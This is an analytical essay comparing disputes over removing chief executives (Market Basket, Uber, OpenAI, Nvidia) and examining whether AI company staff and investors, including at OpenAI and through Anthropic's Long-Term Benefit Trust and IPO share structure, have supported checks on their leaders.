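The three directors thought he ran the business well. One of them, Steve Collins, wrote a private report card that gave him an A for management and a D for "stewardship of the family". In August 2024 the directors gave him a list of five requests: provide budgets, submit capital projects of more than $10 million for approval, bring senior managers to board meetings, help find a successor who was not one of his children, and not celebrate the 2014 walkout. The judge found that he never made concrete progress on them.

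In April 2025 two of the directors heard that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They then learned that the company had, without telling the board, paid employees $15 million to thank them for their support in 2014. That would be $500 each if divided equally among 30,000 people. The directors took this as preparation for another walkout, but Arthur T. denied planning one.

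Before they suspended him on 28 May, they hired lawyers and three public relations firms and sounded out a possible interim chief executive. They also formed a committee that excluded his closest ally on the board, because they expected that director to warn him. They suspended his main lieutenants and two of his children at the same time, all on full pay, while a law firm investigated.

There was no mass walkout. Two weeks later the board's chair, Jay Hachigian, told The Boston Globe that the stores had not been disrupted, that sales were higher than a year earlier and that June bonuses had gone out on time. Hachigian was not a neutral source, but the same article, *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025), also quoted two headquarters employees who supported Arthur T. They described a hostile, stressful office, but neither reported that stores had stopped working. Both asked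 for anonymity because they were afraid of losing their jobs.

Workers' options outside the company had probably changed little since 2014, and they still had the profit-sharing plan. Several other things were different.

The directors had removed the people most able to organize a protest. Two suspended executives, Joe Schmidt and Tom Gordon, visited more than 25 company properties to rally support, although the board had barred them. The board fired both in July, and the company obtained a court order against them. Even then, they did not ask customers to stay away. GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025) reported that they called shopping there a personal choice, and that the message to customers was still unclear eight weeks after the suspension.

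The board also removed Arthur T. gradually, so workers had no sudden loss to react to. It first put him on paid suspension, which left open the possibility that he would return. By the time the directors fired him on 9 September, the stores had run without him for more than three months. Experienced managers the staff already knew kept the business going. The interim chief executive had been chief financial officer for 27 years, and the president the board appointed in April 2026 had joined the company as a 14-year-old bagger. By contrast, OpenAI's board picked an outsider, Emmett Shear, two days after announcing Altman's dismissal.

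A walkout would also have been less likely to succeed in 2025, because the sisters who had joined Arthur T. in buying out his opponents in 2014 now opposed him. Hachigian had noted privately in 2024 that an outside investor was unlikely to provide the $1.2 billion needed to buy out one of the families. Workers could have lost weeks of pay without changing who owned the company.

Finally, eleven years had passed since the 2014 dispute. In June 2025, LeBlanc asked two employees whether they would walk out again. The older one said yes, and the younger one, who did not remember 2014, asked, "Why's it on us?" Two interviews cannot show what 30,000 people thought, but many of them must have joined after the dispute.

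These differences all occurred together, so it is not possible to tell how much each one mattered. The lack of a walkout also does not mean that staff agreed with the board. Some may have wanted Arthur T. back but seen no point in protesting, or been too frightened to protest.

In April 2026 Laster ruled that the directors had acted in good faith and wrote that the company was performing well without Arthur T. Demoulas. Demoulas decided in June not to appeal, though his spokesperson still called the removal a coup, according to Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling* (2026).

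The ruling also bears on how OpenAI's directors acted. Goodwin's summary for clients, *There's Only One Boss* (2026), concludes that Delaware boards may remove a chief executive without giving him time to stop them, as long as they do not actively deceive him, and may keep their plans from a director who is likely to leak them. Like OpenAI's board, Market Basket's directors kept their final plans secret, but they had first spent months telling the chief executive what they wanted him to change, and they had prepared for a revolt.

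### How often investors remove founders

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often investors turn against a founder. The finance researchers Michael Ewens and Matt Marx followed a large group of venture-backed companies through the summer of 2017 and reported in Harvard Business Review that about a fifth of founders were replaced. The rate was similar to turnover in public companies and higher among older start-ups.

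That figure is not the share of founders whom investors forced out, because some founders leave when they see little future for the company or prefer to start a new one, as Ewens and Marx pointed out on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Earlier researchers had asked founders why they left, but the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"* calls this impractical for a database of that size. Investors initiated the removal of at most about a fifth of the founders in Ewens and Marx's sample, and probably fewer.

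Some evidence suggests that investors cause chief executives to be replaced. Annamaria Conti and Stuart Graham compared similar start-ups and found that a change of chief executive became more likely as more prominent investors took part in the funding (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016).

Investors may also have a good reason to replace a founder. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, suggests that doing so improves a start-up's performance. Start-ups that replace a founder tend to do worse than others, but this could be because investors step in when a company is already struggling. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor. Such changes make it easier or harder to hire an outside executive, whether or not a particular start-up is in trouble.

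Investors usually gain the power to remove a chief executive as a start-up grows. Ewens and Malenko, in *Board Dynamics over Startup Lifecycle*, found that founders typically control the board at first, then independent directors hold the deciding vote, and eventually venture investors take control. OpenAI's investors never gained control of the board, because the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Their defence of Altman in 2023 is therefore not an example of how investors act when they control the board. None of these studies measured whether employees supported the founder.

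### The four disputes compared

| Dispute | Staff's side | Investors' or owners' side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Basket, 2014 | Stopped work to bring Arthur T. Demoulas back | Majority owners opposed him; he and his sisters owned the rest | He returned after buying out the majority with his sisters |
| Uber, 2017 | 8 to 10 per cent petitioned for Travis Kalanick's return | Five large investors forced him out; some others supported him | He did not return to management |
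| OpenAI, 2023 | Nearly all threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned | Microsoft and venture firms pressed for his return | He returned after five days |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Some supported Arthur T. Demoulas, but there was no mass walkout | His sisters, with 60 per cent, backed the board | The board fired him and a court upheld it |

The removed chief executive came back in two of the four disputes. Even if these were a random sample of all such disputes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of return would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. They are far from random, because they are well known only because somebody fought back, and a chief executive who leaves quietly at the board's request rarely makes the news. Two of the four also involve the same man and the same company.

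The cases still show that investors sometimes support a check on a successful founder, since Uber's largest investors demanded one. Owners also sometimes oppose a chief executive who resists oversight even when the business is doing well. Market Basket's majority owners backed a board that had no complaint about the company's results. Market Basket's chief executive was dismissed twice, and the outcomes were so different that his popularity with staff can't have determined them by itself.

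Staff did not bring back a chief executive in any of the four cases when the owners were united against it. Market Basket's workers came closest, but they had the support of almost half of the shareholders, as well as the customers.

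## Have AI company staff and investors supported other checks on leaders?

Other attempts to limit the leaders of AI companies are a closer comparison to OpenAI than Uber and Market Basket are. Staff have backed several of these attempts since November 2023, and investors have put more than $200 billion into Anthropic, where a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors.

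Support for a check means more if the supporter has to give something up for it and if the company's leaders oppose it. It also matters whom the check would limit. An employee who wants the government to regulate every AI company is not challenging their own chief executive, who may want the same thing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and forbidding them to reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested profit participation units. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned the month before, refused, even though he said the units made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

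Kokotajlo risked far more than the employees who signed the 2023 letter. He took that risk to stay free to criticize OpenAI's leaders, not to remove any of them. That freedom is a weaker check than the power to dismiss leaders, but outside directors can do little without critics who will talk to them.

Altman said within a day of the article that he had not known about the rule and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published holding company documents, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power over former employees' units. Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew about the rule. OpenAI dropped the rule and most of the bans on criticism less than a week after the first article, and Kokotajlo kept his units.

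OpenAI probably retreated so fast because the rule threatened everyone who held units, including employees who had no complaint about Altman. It would also have worried anyone considering a job there. Current staff gave up nothing by supporting the change, which protected their own pay. Their equity had given them a reason to want Altman back in November 2023, and six months later it gave them a reason to limit the company's power over them. Employees' equity can therefore lead them to support a check as well as to oppose one.

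### Right to Warn and the 2025 court brief

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked the companies to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

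All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Five of the seven former employees gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at one of these companies, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

Four people would have been about half a per cent of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, and the company had grown since then. More employees may have agreed with the letter, because its organizers may have approached very few people. The four signers' anonymity is more telling than their number, because it shows that they did not want to stand out by signing, whereas in 2023 employees would have stood out by not signing.

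OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it agreed that rigorous debate was important and pointing to the anonymous hotline its new board had set up in March. The letter came two weeks after the outcry over the exit agreements, so OpenAI's leaders had little reason to oppose a request for free speech.

Twelve former employees challenged OpenAI's leaders more directly in April 2025 by filing a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The leaders were still planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The former employees argued that this control was essential to the company's mission and that OpenAI had used it to persuade people to join. In effect, they were defending the power that the old board had used against Altman.

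Rosie Campbell, who had signed the employees' letter in 2023, was one of the twelve. She is only one example, but she shows that an employee could demand Altman's return and still want someone to be able to dismiss him, so it would be wrong to count all 745 signatures as votes against checks.

Those of the twelve who still owned units may have been arguing against their own financial interest, because the restructuring was expected to remove the caps on returns. But OpenAI could no longer fire them or deny them promotions. Less than a month after the brief, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The brief may have helped, but the two state attorneys general had much more power over the plan.

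Current employees seem to have had more influence when they objected in private. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dropped a plan to play governments against one another after employees talked of quitting, though the leaders may have had other reasons too. If the threat worked, employees restrained their leaders with the same threat that had brought Altman back. However, they were objecting to one plan, and no leader's job was at stake.

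### Staff letters in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. In March more than 30 employees of the two companies backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the department in a court brief.

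Staff rarely take a competitor's side in public, but these employees were mainly opposing the government, and signatories of the open letter could stay anonymous. Altman had also said he shared Anthropic's limits, so an OpenAI employee who signed was not openly contradicting him.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown between the government and Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the agreement. In response to criticism from staff and outsiders, OpenAI amended the contract to add limits on domestic surveillance. Although employees now had a decision by their own chief executive to object to, they did not threaten to leave en masse.

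The largest of these letters was *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. More than 1,100 people at AI companies had signed it at launch, and the total later reached 1,386. They asked for government action on the pace of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Those are large numbers for an open letter, but a small share of the workforce. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026. Even if every signatory worked at one of these two companies, they would be about 14 per cent of the combined staff, compared with more than 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff in 2023.

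The companies' endorsement made the letter safe to sign, so it is weak evidence of whether employees would oppose their leaders. Government limits would restrict a chief executive, but they would restrict his competitors equally and would not give anyone at the company new power to question or dismiss him. The companies' support also had limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, concluded that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

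### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's seven founders set up the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address who should choose the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust's power comes from a special class of shares.

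These Class T shares pay nothing and carry no vote on most matters, but they let the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The directors would have to do that. If they refused, the trust could replace the directors it elected with people who were willing.

This differs from OpenAI in 2023, where the directors chose their own successors. At Anthropic, a director could lose their seat for wrongly dismissing Amodei or for wrongly protecting him. But the trustees themselves answer to few people. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the company's executives picked the first five. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with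 Anthropic, so the company still has some say in who supervises it.

The trust gained its power slowly. In mid-2024 it could elect one of five directors. TIME reported that this would rise to two that July and three in November, because Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones that triggered each step. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. A month later Jay Kreps, the first director the trust had elected, stepped down. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three remaining directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders.

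Kingston was not sure which directors Anthropic had included in its majority, but he inferred from the numbers that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, might be one. If he is right, at least one of the seats meant to make the board independent belonged to a close relative of the person it supervises. Anthropic had not explained the numbers when he wrote.

The trust has also had trouble keeping all its seats filled. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original five members, left in 2024 to work for the US government. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in July 2026, which brought the trust to four members, and Anthropic planned to appoint a fifth later (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). thezvi considers the present trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. But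 experience of government and large organizations may be more useful than technical knowledge for judging whether a chief executive is honest with the board.

### Who can override the trust?

Before the share sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe", but they meant that the trust could act as a check only while stockholders tolerated it. AI Lab Watch's main objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

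AI Lab Watch later obtained Anthropic's founding document from the state of Delaware. Its article, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, counted the absence of anything alarming as a small point in the trust's favour, but kept its main concerns. One passage in the document seemed to say that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the Class T shares existed, and that only the trust could give up those shares. The article said this reading "seems crazy" because it is hard to reconcile with the failsafe. It also described a clause that gave the trust five days' notice, as long as the whole OpenAI crisis lasted, before the company sold or transferred shares with half the voting power or more.

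The prospectus introduced a different structure with five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on other matters, including the remaining directors |
| E | Employees who are not founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share |
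| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the single Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six to agree with him, and four of them could outvote him. He has less control than many founders of large technology companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the arrangement with Elon Musk's concentrated power at SpaceX. But the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so the other founders may be a weaker check on Amodei in practice than the voting rules suggest.

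thezvi's reading of the prospectus is that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. He says that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, Anthropic has given a legal form to part of what happened at OpenAI. Altman needed his staff to threaten to leave before he could defeat the board. Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat the trust by voting.

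Employees could also use their votes to protect the trustees, since on this reading the founders alone cannot overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023.

The founders' power can end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Until then, the trust can legally have Amodei dismissed but might need the support of some staff for the decision to last.

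### What investors accepted

According to its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Most of that came after it set up the trust. On 19 November it became the first leading AI lab to list on a stock exchange. The listing and a private share sale brought in $107.3 billion, the largest such total in history. About $2 billion of that went to founders selling some of their own shares, so the company has raised about $246 billion in all, not counting any smaller sums between July and November.

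Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. Buyers knew about the company's trust, because the prospectus described it and the press had covered it for weeks.

Some of Anthropic's largest investors accepted shares with no votes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* put Amazon's stake at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent, all in non-voting Class N shares. The $26 billion private sale was also in Class N shares, and Microsoft was one of the buyers. Three years earlier, Microsoft had helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision to remove Sam Altman, although it had no vote on that board.

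These investors are unusual because they also do business with Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. A supplier with a contract that large has less need for a vote. But the members of the public who bought Class A shares had no such contracts, and they also agreed to a structure in which they could not choose a majority of the board.

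### Why an unused check is weaker evidence

Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it was founded, and the trust has never had to test its power against him. Investors who buy shares in such a company accept that someone might use the check, which is much less than accepting its actual use.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a probability *p* that the directors will dismiss the chief executive while he or she owns the shares, and that the dismissal would destroy a fraction *L* of their value. The expected loss is

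*p × L*

One investor might expect a dismissal to cause a loss, *L*, of 40 per cent, but put its probability, *p*, at 2 per cent. Another might put *L* at 5 per cent and *p* at 16 per cent. The expected loss is 0.8 per cent in both cases, so the two investors would pay almost the same price for the shares. They would hardly notice such a small discount on a company whose revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. If the directors did dismiss the chief executive, the first investor would fight them and the second probably would not.

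The price is therefore weak evidence of how investors would behave in a crisis. Microsoft, for example, put $13 billion into OpenAI while the nonprofit's board had full power to dismiss Altman, then worked to bring him back when the board used that power.

During the weekend of OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients repeatedly asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them that it could not (TIME). At least some investors were evidently worried that someone might use a check on Anthropic's leaders, and they kept investing after Israel reassured them. Their investment is partly evidence that they trusted Anthropic to avoid a sudden dismissal. Amodei told TIME that the crisis had made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances made such an event much less likely.

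Israel may have meant only that Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, answer to stockholders and to a trust. If so, investors might not have objected to a dismissal that followed a better process. His answer fits both interpretations.

### What the prospectus warns about

Companies that sell shares to the public must list the risks in a prospectus, so it is a useful place to look for checks on leaders that might worry investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing covered risks. Long lists are common because they protect companies from lawsuits. A warning in one therefore shows that lawyers thought a risk was worth mentioning, but not that investors cared about it.

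The filing describes the control structure as a risk. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says in it that decisions made under this structure could hurt the company's finances, even in the long term, and reduce the value of the public's shares. Anthropic also warns that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, relaying CNBC, adds that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes it harder for shareholders to vote directors out.

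In November 2023, investors feared that directors would dismiss a chief executive too easily. Anthropic's prospectus lists the trust among the risks to investors, but it also lists their limited power to replace the company's leaders.

The filing calls Anthropic's seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That is a reason to give them lasting control, and it implies that the company would lose something important if they left. But this means the company depends on seven people rather than one. The plan for their departure also suggests that Anthropic expects to survive without them. The trust would keep its power, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms.

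Anthropic made one choice that weakens its board's independence. The trust meant to check the company's leaders elects most of the directors, so the Nasdaq exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its leaders, on the committee that handles nominations and governance.

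OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Companies can first submit a draft confidentially, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says they need to publish it only 15 days before they begin presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI may therefore not describe how much it depends on Altman, or what the Foundation's power to replace directors could cost shareholders, until shortly before the sale.

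### A board that did act: Nvidia

A week before Anthropic's listing, another board in the AI industry did part with a famous founder. Jensen Huang had run Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies depend on, for 33 years. On 11 November 2026, after press reports about his private life and a possible threat to national security, the directors met to consider removing him. He left the next day.

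Accounts differ on whether Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang. Mint's *Nvidia stock plunges 14% to over one-year low as Jensen Huang quits* reports that the company said it had accepted his resignation, while Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* (2026) says the board removed him. He may have resigned because he expected to lose the vote.

Nvidia's shares fell 14.3 per cent. If the loss of Huang caused the whole fall, *L* would be roughly 14 per cent for Nvidia. But investors may also have been reacting to the allegations, or to the chance that Congress would investigate the company's sales to China. Some of the damage might have been worse if he had stayed. Shareholders who sell because they expect a company to do worse without its founder are not necessarily asking for him back.

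Unlike OpenAI's board, Nvidia's directors had a successor ready. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, immediately became interim chief executive and promised to keep to the existing strategy. Staff and investors also knew roughly what the allegations were, because newspapers had been reporting them for two weeks. But the Nvidia case is a poor test of support for oversight in general, because the concerns included a suspected foreign spy, and few boards will ever have such an obvious reason to act.

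### When staff and investors have supported checks

| Episode | Whom it limited | Cost to supporters | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI, in its power over leavers | Very high for Kokotajlo, none for most staff | Retreated within a week |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies, in punishing critics | Risk to careers; current OpenAI staff stayed anonymous | Agreed that debate mattered |
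| Former employees' brief, 2025 | OpenAI's leaders, through the nonprofit | Possibly some loss on their units | Opposed, then kept nonprofit control |
| Plan involving governments, reported in 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, on one plan | Their jobs, if they carried out the threat | Dropped the plan |
| Defense Department letters, 2026 | Mainly the government | Low for most | OpenAI agreed in words but signed a contract |
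| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | All leading AI companies | Low | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Anthropic's trust, since 2023 | Anthropic's leaders, through the board | Little or no say in choosing most directors | Designed it themselves |

Current staff have given the most public support to limits that their leaders also favoured or that applied mainly to others. Most of the people who openly supported limits on their own company's leaders had left the company. Anthropic's investors have accepted a powerful check on its leaders, but the founders designed it, and nobody has yet used it to remove a leader.

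This pattern could arise even if employees strongly supported checks. Employees who want their chief executive to be better supervised may not want to sign their names to that demand while working for him, and organizers of open letters tend to ask for things that many people can sign. The seven episodes also include only those that became public. Employees who privately talk a leader out of something leave no public letter, and the plan involving governments became known only because reporters investigated Altman for other reasons.

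The exit agreements are the clearest exception, because OpenAI's leaders gave up a real power over their critics. Current employees could support that change without risking their jobs or equity. Kokotajlo and Kalinowski are a different kind of exception, because both gave something up, or were ready to, over a decision by OpenAI's leaders, but each acted as an individual. None of these episodes involved a large part of a company's current staff publicly asking for someone to have the power to dismiss their chief executive.
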